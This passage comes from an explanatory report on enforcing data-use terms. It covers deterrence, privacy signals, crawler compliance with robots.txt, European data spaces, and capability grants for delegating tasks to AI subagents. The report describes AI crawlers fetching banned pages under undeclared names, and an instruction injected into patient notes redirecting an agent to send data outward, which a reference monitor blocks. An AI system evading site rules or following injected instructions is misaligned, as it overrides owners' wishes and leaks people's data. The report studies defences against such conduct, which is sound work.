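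The auction is a form of accountability only in a loose sense, because the word ordinarily implies that someone must answer for what they did. Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues suggest "deterrence" as a possible name for the wider idea, and note that many computer systems described as accountable supply only evidence or a verdict and leave punishment to others. HTTPA is one of these, since it produces an audit trail but does not penalise misuse.

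The definition is also much weaker than deterrence. Suppose an employee of the institute sells the record for €50,000 and, if caught, keeps the money but pays a fine of €60,000. A caught seller is €10,000 worse off and has therefore been punished. But if the hospital catches only one seller in a hundred, the fine costs a seller €600 on average. To deter someone who weighs only money, the fine F and the probability p of paying it must outweigh the gain g:

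p × F > g

With p at 1%, the fine would have to exceed €5 million, more than most employees could pay. Feigenbaum and colleagues leave open whether accountability should require a higher probability, and mention one half as a possible threshold. Even at one half, the €60,000 fine would cost a seller only €30,000 on average. Raising the chance of detection is usually more realistic than raising the fine, and losing a career may matter more than either.

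### Warning emails at an American hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre that tested whether telling employees their misuse had been noticed would reduce it. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had, without permission, opened records of patients they were not treating. Of these, 219 received an email the same night saying that the system had identified them opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

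| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The difference is very large for such a cheap measure. Monitoring alone evidently did not stop 40% of the unwarned group from repeating the access. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomised, although they write that the centre chose the recipients at random. One of the three researchers worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access, but the gap is too wide for subtle bias to explain easily.

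It is less clear why the emails worked. The centre suspended discipline during the trial and punished all the offenders afterwards, so no one stopped because they had seen a colleague lose a job. Some recipients presumably feared punishment. Others may have stopped because they learned that looking up a relative's record was a violation. The trial covered only people who had already been caught once, so it did not measure how well monitoring deters first offences.

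Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. This suggests curiosity about a particular person more than theft for sale. The hospital's employees also had to use its record system, which logged their access under their names. The system does not log a research institute's analysis of a downloaded copy, and the institute's staff receive no warning email.

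### Machine-readable signals on the web

Several signals tried on the web let a recipient's software read what someone wants, or what a site promises to do, but don't force anyone to comply. They differ in how easily others can notice a breach and in what happens after one.

| Signal | What it expresses | Who can notice a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P compact policy | A site's summary of how it uses cookies | Anyone, if the code is faulty, but few people if the promise is false | Possible legal action for deception |
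| Do Not Track | A user's request that sites not track them | Outsiders, but only in part | None in most cases |
| Global Privacy Control | A user's refusal to let a site sell or share their data | A regulator with a test browser, in part | Fines under California law |
| robots.txt | A site's rules for automated visitors | The site, from its own logs | Blocking, bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit |

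The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a 2002 web standard for writing privacy policies that browsers could process. Its compact policies summarised a site's treatment of cookies in codes of three or four characters, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide which cookies to block. A site could therefore get its cookies accepted by sending the right codes, whether or not they were true.

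In January 2002, Lorrie Cranor, who worked on the standard, responded to a proposal for a policy that would pass the browser's filter but include an extra code meaning, in her words, "just kidding". She wrote that the site would still be making a statement about its practices, and that many people expected the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, to consider the trick deceptive.

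The threat had little effect. Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010, *Token Attempt*) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 (34%). Many of these errors may have been careless. But the automated check could find only invalid codes and contradictions, so it would have passed a well-formed policy that misdescribed the site. Leon and colleagues concluded that users could not rely on the policies unless regulators acted against false ones. A few years later, new privacy signals reminded Cranor (2013, *Necessary But Not Sufficient*) of the 1990s discussions that had led to P3P.

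Do Not Track was one of these newer signals. From 2011, browsers could send it with every page request, but American law did not require sites to obey it. A 2013 California law required them only to disclose how they responded. Most large advertising companies ignored the signal, and the group trying to standardise it closed in 2019.

Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, works in nearly the same way, but California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid opt-out from the sale of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state attorney general's claims that it had ignored the signal, among other violations. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, again partly over opt-out signals.

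These cases give companies a reason to comply that Do Not Track never did, though they don't show how many sites comply. They also depend on a breach that outsiders can test for. An investigator can switch the signal on, visit a site, and see whether the page still contacts advertising companies. An investigator couldn't use a similar visit to find out that an institute had analysed a patient's record for an insurer.

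### AI crawlers and robots.txt

A robots.txt file lists which parts of a website automated programs, called crawlers, may visit. In 2011 Feigenbaum and colleagues used it as an example of accountability that takes little effort. Crawlers can ignore the file, but the site's logs record which pages each one visited. The site can then block an offender, and when a reputable search engine breaks the rules, the press reports it.

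Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well bots obey robots.txt. On a busy website run by their university, they replaced the file every two weeks with a stricter one. On average, bots complied 62% of the time with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, 31% with a limit to one section of the site, and 26% with a ban on all pages. Many bots already waited 30 seconds before the request was added, which explains part of the decline.

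Under the total ban, a bot could fetch only the robots.txt file itself, so compliance is the share of its requests that went to that file:

| Name the bot gave | Operator | Operator promises to respect the file | Compliance with the total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 20% |
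| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome | Anyone | Unknown | 1% |

The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that operators behave better when they have a reputation to lose. HeadlessChrome is a browser without a screen that anyone can run, so its misconduct doesn't damage any company's reputation. Applebot does not fit, because Apple has plenty of reputation to lose and had promised to comply. Some of its violations may come from impostors, since any program can call itself Applebot. In the test of the total ban, 15 of 47 bots never checked the file.

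Later reports give less reason to rely on promises. In August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare documented Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had banned its crawler, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Perplexity used undeclared names and changing network addresses, which makes it much harder to tell from the logs who fetched a page. A year later, Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reported that the bot ChatGPT uses to fetch pages was reaching sites that had banned it, although it had complied fully with the total ban in early 2025. OpenAI now states in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to this bot, so its rules allow fetches that site owners consider a breach.

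Blocking offenders can also hurt the site that blocks them. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of the crawler requests in one classification came from bots with several uses. A site that blocks such a bot to keep its pages out of AI training may also disappear from search results. Some sites will therefore tolerate breaches they have detected.

### Hidden use, lasting harm and sensitive logs

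Misuse can't be penalised unless someone detects it, and a recipient who controls the machine can often keep it out of the log. UK Biobank learned of the first listing on Xianyu from an anonymous researcher, not from its own records. Hospitals can make detection more likely by adding a different fictitious patient to each recipient's copy. If that patient turns up in a listing, the hospital knows whose copy leaked. Weitzner and colleagues describe a similar measure at Apple, which put the buyer's name in the songs it sold without copy protection. But a careful thief can remove such marks, and Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that people have often defeated publishers' watermarks. Marks also don't expose misuse if the insurer keeps the data to itself.

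Another way to expose hidden use, modelled on credit reporting, is to make decision-makers justify their decisions. An insurer that had to name the data behind every premium would find it harder to use the patient's record. It could still lie, but a false justification would be an additional offence, and an auditor might uncover it by checking whether the named data produces that premium.

Even if the hospital catches the culprit and a fine compensates the patient, a published diagnosis cannot be made secret again. Weitzner and colleagues accept that violations will continue and judge a system only by whether it encourages compliance and makes violators more likely to be held accountable. That standard is reasonable when each violation does limited damage, but it is a poor one for a database of 500,000 people, where one leak can expose everyone. The hospital still needs prevention there.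 Feigenbaum and colleagues likewise present accountability as a complement to preventive security.

Detailed logs create their own privacy risk. An entry showing that a cancer specialist opened the patient's record reveals much about her health, even if the log contains no diagnosis. Joho the Blog's *Why accountability now?* (2005) objected that a system that tracks every act to catch the guilty few would look like the infrastructure of a police state if it existed offline. Weitzner and colleagues themselves argue that people who fear being watched may avoid controversial reading, and acknowledge the paradox of protecting privacy by keeping more data.

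Cryptography can reduce this conflict. In some digital cash schemes, buyers stay anonymous unless they spend the same coin twice, which reveals their identity. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe how police officers could submit encrypted reports of their wiretaps. A joint computation would then count the wiretaps and check that each one followed the rules, without revealing whom the police are investigating. Both methods need a rule that software can check. Software can't check a rule like "research only", so someone would probably have to read the log.

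Finally, penalising misuse requires knowing who is responsible. UK Biobank could cut off the institutions behind the listings, but at least two of the culprits had used a colleague's account. Attribution is even harder when AI agents pass work to one another. Penalties may also fail to deter companies that are easy to identify. *Privacy Management and Accountability in Global Organisations* (Pearson, 2014) notes that some may ignore privacy requirements and pay the penalties if caught, though it adds that enforcement and sanctions were increasing worldwide.

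Taking the money in advance removes the need to find the violator. The computer scientist Butler Lampson proposed that strangers attach a one-dollar pledge to each email. The dollar goes to charity if the recipient marks the message as spam, and the recipient never has to learn who sent it. Feigenbaum and colleagues point out that a bulk mailer will still send the messages if they earn more than the forfeited dollars. The research institute's deposit has the same weakness.

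## European data spaces: contracts, connectors and what they enforce

Misuse is easier to penalise when the hospital knows which organisation received the record and can prove what that organisation agreed to. A data space helps with both. It is a network whose members keep their data on their own systems and exchange it directly, under machine-readable contracts that their software negotiates. Each member runs a connector, software that publishes offers, checks the other side's credentials and controls transfers.

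Much of the design comes from the International Data Spaces Association (IDSA), a non-profit that Germany's Fraunhofer Society launched in 2015. IDSA published a reference architecture and the early versions of the Dataspace Protocol, which defines the messages connectors exchange. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, now maintains the protocol. Its projects also include Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC), the connector software used in Catena-X, the car industry's data space.

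### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the hospital and the institute belong to the same data space and both run Eclipse connectors. Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Control Plane*, the project's documentation, describes most of what happens next:

1. Catalogue: the institute's connector asks for the hospital's catalogue and presents signed credentials, such as proof of accreditation. The hospital's connector checks them against an access policy that the institute never sees, and lists only the datasets open to the institute.
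2. Offer: each dataset comes with a policy in ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language), the W3C standard for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties.
3. Negotiation: the institute's connector requests a contract based on the offer. The connectors exchange messages until both record the contract as final or one of them ends the process.
4. Agreement: the hospital's connector sends an agreement that contains the policy and names the institute. The agreement entitles the institute to request the data.
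5. Transfer: the institute's systems fetch the record from an address the hospital opens for them, using an access token. Alternatively, the hospital sends the record to storage that the institute controls.
6. Logging: both connectors store the state of every negotiation and transfer. IDSA's architecture adds a clearing house, a service that logs transactions for billing and as evidence.

*Data usage control* (Turkmayali, 2023), an IDSA introduction, says that the parties may negotiate the terms. The connector tested in *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) did not allow this. Lee and Lee ran twelve negotiations on the version of EDC developed for Catena-X, and in five of them the recipient asked for a wider or narrower permission than the one offered. The provider's connector accepted each request but returned an agreement containing its own published policy, which the recipient's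 connector rejected because it did not match the request. Every completed agreement contained the policy the provider had stored at that moment. The institute can therefore only accept or refuse the hospital's terms.

IDSA's *Dataspace Protocol 2024-1* covers the messages that set up and control an exchange, but not the transfer of the data itself. It does not require a connector to have a policy engine or any monitoring. Two connectors can therefore complete an exchange correctly even if the recipient's software cannot apply the policy it has accepted.

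### Use in 2026

Catena-X is the most prominent deployment. Its members exchange company certificates, the carbon footprints of parts and information for tracing components without a central data store. Cofinity-X's *Which app provider is the perfect fit for me* (2026) reported in June that certified apps covered nine such uses. According to Deutsche Telekom's *Past events*, its subsidiary T-Systems is helping Ford connect more than 70 suppliers. Catena-X announced that data exchange between the Chinese and European car industries was due to start in mid-November, after a pilot project.

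Small suppliers have been slower to join. Catena-X's *€23 million Data Space Accelerator launched to fast-track SME integration* describes subsidies of up to €30,000 each for small and medium-sized companies to connect and put two uses into operation during 2026. The size of the subsidy suggests that many of them do not yet expect joining to pay for itself. IDSA's trade-fair slides, *Industrial Data Spaces in Action 2026*, include a chart in which the research firm Gartner places data spaces at the "Innovation Trigger", the first stage of its cycle for new technologies.

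Standards bodies have made more progress on data-space messages than on usage rules. In *Standardization is shaping the future of data spaces* (September 2026), IDSA expected the Dataspace Protocol to become an international standard late that year and listed usage control policies among the areas that still need formal work.

### The patient's terms in ODRL

ODRL can express all three of the patient's terms. In plain pseudo-code, the agreement might read:

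```
AGREEMENT   provider: hospital    recipient: institute
            data: patient record

PERMISSION  use
            if the institute's accreditation is active
            and the purpose is research

PERMISSION  distribute
            if the next holder's purpose is research
            duty: inform the patient first
            duty: give the next holder these same terms

OBLIGATION  delete
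            before 1 December 2029
```

A duty listed under a permission is a condition of that permission, so the institute may pass the record on only after telling the patient. The obligation to delete is separate from the permission and applies whatever else the institute does.

*Policy Patterns for Usage Control in Data Spaces* (Dam, Krimbacher and Neumaier, 2023) gives a similar policy, under which the recipient may read up to 1,024 mebibytes of a file, must anonymise it and must delete it before a set date. The paper also collects common types of rule and identifies who would have the facts needed to check each one. The provider can count accesses, measure the amount of data and check the time, so it can refuse access in advance. It depends on the recipient or a third party for facts about purpose and deletion, and on the recipient alone for facts about redistribution. The paper therefore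 classes enforcement of these rules as "detective", meaning the provider can at best find out about a breach.

Applied to the patient's record, the division looks like this:

| Term | Who would enforce it | What the hospital's connector can do |
|---|---|---|
| The institute must be accredited | Hospital's connector | Check the credential and refuse the contract |
| Use only for research | Institute's staff | Check the purpose that the institute declares |
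| Tell the patient before passing the record on | Institute's staff or software | Nothing, once the institute has a copy |
| Pass the record on only under the same terms | Institute's staff or connector | Nothing, once the institute has a copy |
| Delete before 1 December 2029 | Institute's staff or software | Refuse new transfers after that date |

The hospital's software fully enforces only the accreditation rule, which is ordinary access control. The patient's own terms depend on the institute.

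### Duties that no component carries out

When the Eclipse policy engine reaches a constraint such as "accreditation is active", it runs the function that developers have written and registered for that constraint. Developers also choose the stages at which a rule applies, such as catalogue requests or negotiation, and the engine filters the rule out at every other stage. This saves the connector from repeating a check it has already made. But if nobody has bound the deletion rule to any stage, the engine always skips it, even though it remains in the agreement.

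The documentation uses "obligation" loosely. In one example, an obligation requires the recipient to be an accredited manufacturer, which is a condition of access. A developer who follows that example will write software that handles "obligations" only by checking credentials.

Lee and Lee found the same gap across the whole set of components. No part of EDC changes the data to fulfil a duty, and ODRL does not specify which component should carry out a duty. Lee and Lee traced a duty from Catena-X's standard vocabulary through a real negotiation, and it arrived intact in the final agreement on both sides. The policy stayed attached and both connectors could read it, but nothing compelled the recipient to follow it. In a separate test with seven files past their expiry date, all seven remained readable when no component acted on the duty, and none were readable once Lee and Lee added a component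 that did. The test's design guaranteed this result, so it doesn't measure how often real companies miss deadlines.

A new kind of duty also needs a change to the connector, because the standard version rejects terms outside its vocabulary. Lee and Lee added a duty to hide fields of a given sensitivity before an AI agent receives them. The change took 18 lines in four existing files and two short new files. It only made the term valid in a contract, so they had to separately build the software that hides the fields.

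Eclipse connectors are more useful when the recipient needs continuing access. The hospital can offer a query service instead of a file and limit the agreement to, for example, 100 days. A component called the policy monitor can periodically recheck the institute's credentials and end access if they have lapsed. It can't take back data the institute has already received.

If the patient withdraws consent, the hospital can revoke the agreement, but how quickly this takes effect depends on what the software checks. Lee and Lee compared three ways of checking permission before each request:

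| What the software checked | First refusal after revocation | Requests allowed in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement and the list of revoked agreements, every time | 34 milliseconds | 0 |
| The same, but reusing each answer for five seconds | About 5 seconds | 99 |
| The agreement only | None within the 30-second test | 439 |

The last version failed because this connector records revocations in a separate register and leaves the agreement unchanged. A developer could easily overlook the register because the agreement still looks valid. Checking everything on each request added about 20 milliseconds, which a researcher running a few queries would not notice.

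### LUCON and MYDATA

Two Fraunhofer institutes built software that controls the data as well as the transfer. LUCON, from Fraunhofer AISEC, is part of the Trusted Connector. *Der Trusted Connector im Industrial Data Space* (Schütte, Brost and Wessel, 2018) explains that LUCON labels data when it arrives and keeps the labels with the data as apps process it.

Suppose the institute runs a Trusted Connector and receives the record. LUCON labels it private. The institute's analysis apps run in isolated containers with no direct network connection, so every message between them or to the outside passes through a central component. A rule there can block private data from leaving or send it through an anonymisation service first. It can also log a message or delete data from a service. Before any data flows, LUCON checks the planned route through the apps and warns the operator if some combination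 of events would break a rule.

Apps can add, change or remove the labels, so a badly configured app can remove the record's restrictions. LUCON controls only what happens inside the connector, so if the route ends in the institute's ordinary database, anyone with access to that database can copy the record.

When a Trusted Connector sends data to another, it can attach two kinds of sticky policy, LUCON rules and ODRL terms. The receiving connector applies LUCON rules itself, and attestation can show the sender that the receiver is running the expected software. Schütte and his co-authors write that ODRL terms cannot be enforced automatically and serve as a provable agreement between the operators. The patient's terms above would be in this category unless somebody translated them into LUCON rules.

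MYDATA, from Fraunhofer IESE, intercepts data moving between systems and can alter it. Turkmayali's example is a rule that removes all customer addresses before data goes to outsiders. The hospital could use such a rule to strip the patient's name and address from the record. The removal happens on the hospital's machine, so it works even if the institute is dishonest. But it protects only the removed fields, so the institute can still use the test results however it likes.

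| Mechanism | What it can do | What it needs from the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipse connector | Refuse a transfer or end one | Valid credentials |
| LUCON | Block, reroute, log or delete labelled data | A Trusted Connector with suitable rules |
| MYDATA at the hospital | Block data or mask fields before release | Nothing |
| MYDATA at the institute | Block data or mask fields during later use | The software, correctly installed at every exit |

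*A Survey of Dataspace Connector Implementations* (Dam, Klausner and colleagues, 2023) found patchy support for these features. An industry report had listed nine connectors as open source, but only four had publicly available code. One of the four, the IDS Dataspace Connector, implemented 9 of IDSA's 21 policy classes. Nobody had changed the Trusted Connector's code since April 2022. The survey is more than three years old, and EDC in particular has developed a great deal since, but Lee and Lee's 2026 tests show that it still has no component that carries out duties.

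### What IDSA leaves to contracts

IDSA's *Policy Enforcement*, a chapter of its reference architecture, explains that technical measures can replace or accompany legal contracts, and that contracts can make up for what the technology cannot do, but it gives priority to technical enforcement. In its example, a recipient may use data only while its connector is in the European Union, and must log each use with the clearing house. A decision point at the recipient checks the location, and a separate execution point writes the log entry. The standard Eclipse connector has no execution point for duties.

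IDSA's rulebook is more selective. In its chapter *Policies*, the recommended protection depends on how sensitive the data is:

| Sensitivity | IDSA's example | Recommended enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Public weather data | Monitoring, and legal action if somebody detects misuse |
| Medium | Shipping information | Detailed logs, regular automated checks, auditors for disputes, contracts |
| High | Personal health data | Processing in a confined environment, mandatory encryption, checks at each use |

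The rulebook reasonably argues that a system guaranteeing control would cost too much for data of little value. By the same standard, the patient's record needs more than an ODRL agreement and an Eclipse connector.

Other projects divide the rules in a similar way. Software in DS2, a European research project, evaluates the rules it can before a transfer and logs the rest with the agreement. Other software or a person must then carry those out. The log makes the promise easier to prove, as a trust authority's log does.

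### Bringing researchers to the data

The European Union has chosen confinement for research on health records. Under its European Health Data Space regulation, researchers will not usually negotiate for copies through a connector, although the system is called a data space. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research access apply from March 2029.

*Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments relating to the secondary use*, a legal analysis of the scheme, describes the procedure. The institute applies to a health data access body, a public authority that decides on such requests. If the institute shows a justified purpose and adequate safeguards, the body issues a data permit. The researchers work with the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that restricts what they can take out. They normally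 see anonymised data, or pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes) if the project requires it. An institute that needs only a statistic can request it without seeing any records.

This arrangement handles the patient's terms better than a contract can. The environment's operator can see which analyses the researchers run and compare them with the permit. The operator is also responsible for deleting the records from its own machines after three years, so no one has to ask the institute to confirm deletion. The institute never holds the records, so it can't forward them.

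The protection depends on what leaves the environment, as the tables exported from UK Biobank's platform showed. According to *European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, a compliance website, the European environments must vet outputs and keep audit logs, and an access body can disable the export of raw records. UK Biobank's estimate suggested that manual vetting would need a large staff, and the European system will cover many more data holders.

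Confinement has other drawbacks. Researchers have to use the tools the environment provides, and the hospital still hands the record to the operator, whose system will hold the data of many hospitals and attract attackers. Patients also lose the ability to set individual terms. They may opt out under Article 71 of the regulation, but SPMS (2025), a Portuguese public health body, explains that the regulation defines the permitted purposes. The patient in the example could refuse entirely, but could not agree on condition that the hospital notifies her of each transfer.

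Data spaces can offer confinement too. Schütte and his co-authors propose leaving sensitive data with its owner and sending the analysis program to it as an app. According to the Eclipse documentation, a provider can also offer a computation instead of a file. The hospital could offer a service that counts bad reactions by age group, and its connector would control every query. This would give the hospital more control than any duty attached to a copy, although it would have to pay for the computing and check the answers.

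### "Data sovereignty"

Supporters of data spaces promise data sovereignty, which IDSA's website defines as the owner having "full control over the data". That is a fair description before a transfer. The hospital decides who sees its offer, which credentials a recipient needs and on what terms it will release the record, and no central platform holds a copy. After the transfer, the software gives the hospital far less than full control.

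In *On the need for strong sovereignty in data ecosystems* (2022), Lohmöller, Pennekamp and colleagues argued that sovereignty in effect ends when the owner shares the data. Members of a data space may have to be certified before they join, but afterwards the owner cannot watch what a recipient does or obtain credible proof that it kept the terms. A recipient that pays per use also has a financial motive to under-report its use.

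Between companies, a contract may still be enough. Suppose a supplier tells a car maker the carbon footprint of a part, on condition that the car maker does not pass it to the supplier's competitors. Each company knows who the other is, both hold the same signed terms, and they expect to do business for years. If the figure leaks, the supplier's loss is mostly financial, and a court can order the car maker to pay for it. The supplier already has good evidence of what they agreed from the connector. Enforcing the condition technically inside the car maker's systems would cost both companies more than the risk justifies.

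Lohmöller and colleagues answer that a lawsuit needs proof. They assume a "malicious-but-cautious" recipient, which breaks any rule it can break without leaving evidence but follows the rest for fear of being sued. Such a car maker would not give the supplier's figures to a competitor who might reveal the leak. It might well use them in its own price negotiations, where the supplier would notice only that the buyer was bargaining harder. A small supplier may also hesitate to sue its largest customer even with proof. Contracts therefore protect best when misuse becomes visible outside the recipient and the company that shared the data can risk suing.

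The patient is in a weaker position than the supplier because the agreement is between the hospital and the institute, and she depends on the hospital to enforce it. Money would not undo a leak. Her record therefore justifies the burden of confinement, which a carbon footprint would not.

Contracts also assume that the organisation that signed them controls whatever handles the data. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that already choose datasets and negotiate for them through Eclipse connectors. Lee and Lee point out, however, that the program using the data may be several delegations away from the company that can be sued.

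## Writing a policy into a delegated task

When the research team's agent starts a subagent to tabulate the patients' records, it gives the subagent a task object containing whatever terms the agent has written, rather than a contract for both to sign. Most proposals for making those terms machine-readable date from 2026 and borrow heavily from older work on access tokens.

### What a task policy would contain

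A policy on the patient's record says what anyone may do with that record. A task involves more than the record. The subagent will run queries, send messages, write files and perhaps start subagents of its own, and it will produce tables that did not exist when the patient set her terms. A task policy therefore has to govern a worker as well as a file. For the tabulating job it might read:

| Part | Example |
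|---|---|
| Purpose | Count bad reactions to the drug by age group |
| Data labels | Trial records, without names and addresses |
| Operations | Read, compute and send |
| Destinations | The team's folder and the team's leader |
| Remaining delegation depth | One further level of subagents |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |
| Duties | Delete working copies at the end, and tell the patient before passing her record on |
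| Conditions for stopping | Three failed attempts, or an order from the team |

A data policy does not need the stopping conditions in the last row, because a file takes no actions. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) calls the omission of stopping conditions a common source of runaway behaviour. Its example is a hospital system in which one agent directs three subagents that prepare a patient's discharge. The system must stop if information missing from the chart is still missing after two hours, or if a clinician overrides it. The agents may read the chart without asking, but a clinician must approve the discharge instructions they draft, and they may never sign the discharge order. They must delete their notes on the patient when the episode of care closes.

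Arora and colleagues wrote this format for people who specify systems, and they have not yet tested it on a real system. They expect software to handle lists of permitted tools, retention periods and approval steps, but they think a purpose is much harder to express.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a policy that a program can check. A person or organisation signs a "mandate" that lists the tools an agent may use. For each tool, the mandate can limit the arguments, set a quota, and specify whether a call runs automatically, waits for a human's confirmation or never runs. A tool gateway compares every call with the mandate. Limits are deliberately restricted to lists, numeric ranges and exact matches, so that an auditor can see in one line why the gateway refused a call. The mandate also includes the purpose as text, which the gateway only copies into its log.

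### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

A task policy achieves little if the subagent logs in with the team's password. A capability token is an unforgeable object that grants one specific permission, such as reading the records of one trial. The database checks this token rather than the subagent's identity. Attenuation is the rule that a holder may pass on a narrower token but never a wider one.

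In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) showed a simple way to enforce attenuation. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a fingerprint computed with HMAC, a hash function that takes a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the fingerprint of a text, but nobody can work out the key from the fingerprint.

Suppose the team's database holds a secret key k and issues a macaroon with the random identifier n. The research agent passes it to the tabulating subagent, which passes it to a formatting subagent:

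s₀ = HMAC(k, n)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "trial 12 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 18:00")

The database computes s₀ and s₁ and gives the research agent the identifier, the caveat "trial 12 only" and s₁. The agent adds "read only", using s₁ as the key, and passes s₂ to the tabulating subagent in place of s₁. The tabulating subagent adds "before 18:00" and passes s₃ to the formatting subagent. When the formatting subagent makes a request, the database recomputes the chain from k, confirms that it ends in s₃, and checks that all three caveats hold.

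The formatting subagent can add a fourth caveat because it has s₃, the key for adding one. To drop "before 18:00", it would have to present s₂, which it never received and cannot compute from s₃. To drop "read only", it would need s₁ to compute a new final value.

The construction guarantees that nobody receives more authority than the giver had, but it leaves the giver to decide whether to pass on less. A research agent that is careless, or that an injected instruction has taken over, can pass on s₁ unchanged. Birgisson and colleagues also concede that only the database can check the token, because checking requires k. They outline a public-key variant without this drawback.

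A caveat can also require proof from another service. The database could require a fresh confirmation from the hospital's notification service that it has notified the patient, which makes notification a condition of access. Like other access rules, this doesn't work for a duty that falls due after access is granted. A caveat saying "delete within three years" would either block every request, because the data hasn't been deleted yet, or have no effect, if a programmer set the database to treat it as always true.

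### The formatting subagent's grant

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, bring these ideas to AI agents. In their system each agent holds a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the holder, p the purpose, L the data labels the holder may handle, O the operations, S the destinations (or "sinks"), d the remaining delegation depth, and r whether the grant has been revoked. A reference monitor outside the language model keeps all the grants in a table. It permits an action only if the agent holds the grant, the declared purpose falls within p, and the operation, labels and destination are in O, L and S. Every grant further up the chain must also be active.

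An agent may create a grant G′ for a subagent only if:

p′ ⪯ p,  L′ ⊆ L,  O′ ⊆ O,  S′ ⊆ S,  d′ < d

The symbol ⊆ means "contains nothing outside", and ⪯ means that the new purpose is the same as the old one or a subdivision of it. Suppose the research agent has counted the reactions and wants a subagent to lay out the table:

| Part | Research agent | Formatting subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | reactions | reactions/format |
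| Labels | patient records, reaction counts | reaction counts |
| Operations | read, transform, send, delegate | transform, send |
| Destinations | team leader, team folder | team leader |
| Depth | 1 | 0 |

The grant passes every test. If an instruction hidden in a patient's notes leads the research agent to add an outside email address to the subagent's destinations, the monitor refuses to create the grant, and the subagent never starts. If the team cancels the job, the monitor revokes the research agent's grant and with it the subagent's, even if the subagent is still in a queue and runs an hour later.

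The example depends on a step outside the grants. A table computed from patient records carries the records' label, so a trusted component has to declassify the counts before the subagent may handle them. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave the declassification rules to whoever builds a production system. Purposes are strings, and the monitor accepts "reactions/format" as part of "reactions" because the text begins the same way. It can't check whether the subagent is actually formatting. The grant has no field for duties, and the implementation leaves out expiry, although the designers say a deployment could add it.

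AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, puts authority in signed tokens. A policy engine issues a token for one action on one resource, with a lifetime and a budget of calls. When an agent delegates, it signs the new token itself, and the rule is:

a′ = a,  r′ = r,  b′ ≤ b,  e′ ≤ e,  d′ < d

Each delegation must keep the action a and the resource r the same (r no longer means a revocation mark here), must not increase the budget b or extend the expiry time e, and must reduce the depth d. Before a call reaches a tool, a gateway checks the chain backwards from the subagent's token to the policy engine's signature. It checks each signature and each narrowing, and whether anyone has revoked a link.

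The signatures give an auditor evidence of which agent delegated what. But because the resource cannot change, an agent with a token for the patient records cannot narrow it to cover only the counts. The deployer would have to define the counts as a separate resource. DelegateGuard handles that case more easily.

Both rules compare each child only with its parent, so they don't limit what the children may do together. If an agent with a budget of ten queries gives five subagents ten each, each grant satisfies b′ ≤ b, but the group could make fifty queries unless the gateway also counts them against a common total. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as one of the open points of the Mandato design.

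### Permissions shrink and duties do not

Subset rules are right for permissions and wrong for duties. If a task policy listed duties as one more field that a holder may narrow, an agent could drop "delete the working copies" and the monitor would accept it as a smaller set. For duties the relation has to run the other way:

permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)

duties(child) ⊇ duties(parent)

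The two lines have the same rationale, since removing a permission and adding a duty both leave the subagent fewer ways to comply with the policy. Racioppi comes closest to stating this. A sub-mandate can only narrow the permitted tools and the period of validity and add conditions, and a call that needs human confirmation cannot become automatic further down the chain of delegation. However, those conditions are tests of things such as the time of day or the session, so they do not oblige an agent to do anything.

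Copying every duty to every subagent also causes problems. The formatting subagent may send messages only to the team's leader, so if it inherits the duty to tell the patient, it cannot comply. Giving it the patient's address would fix this but would disclose personal data it does not otherwise need. If the agent splits the records among ten subagents, all ten have to delete their copies, but the patient does not want ten messages about one transfer. A usable policy would have to specify which duties apply to each copy, which need to be performed only once, and who performs them.

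When a duty outlasts the subagent, whoever delegated the task is the natural candidate to take it over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies this principle to liability and holds that an agent is responsible for the whole task it accepted and cannot blame its subcontractors. For long chains, it suggests "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human for renewed authority. An agent has no money or legal standing, so in practice the liability would fall on the company that runs it.

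Few proposals carry duties at all:

| Proposal | Duties | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | None, though a caveat can require an act before access | Prototype, measured |
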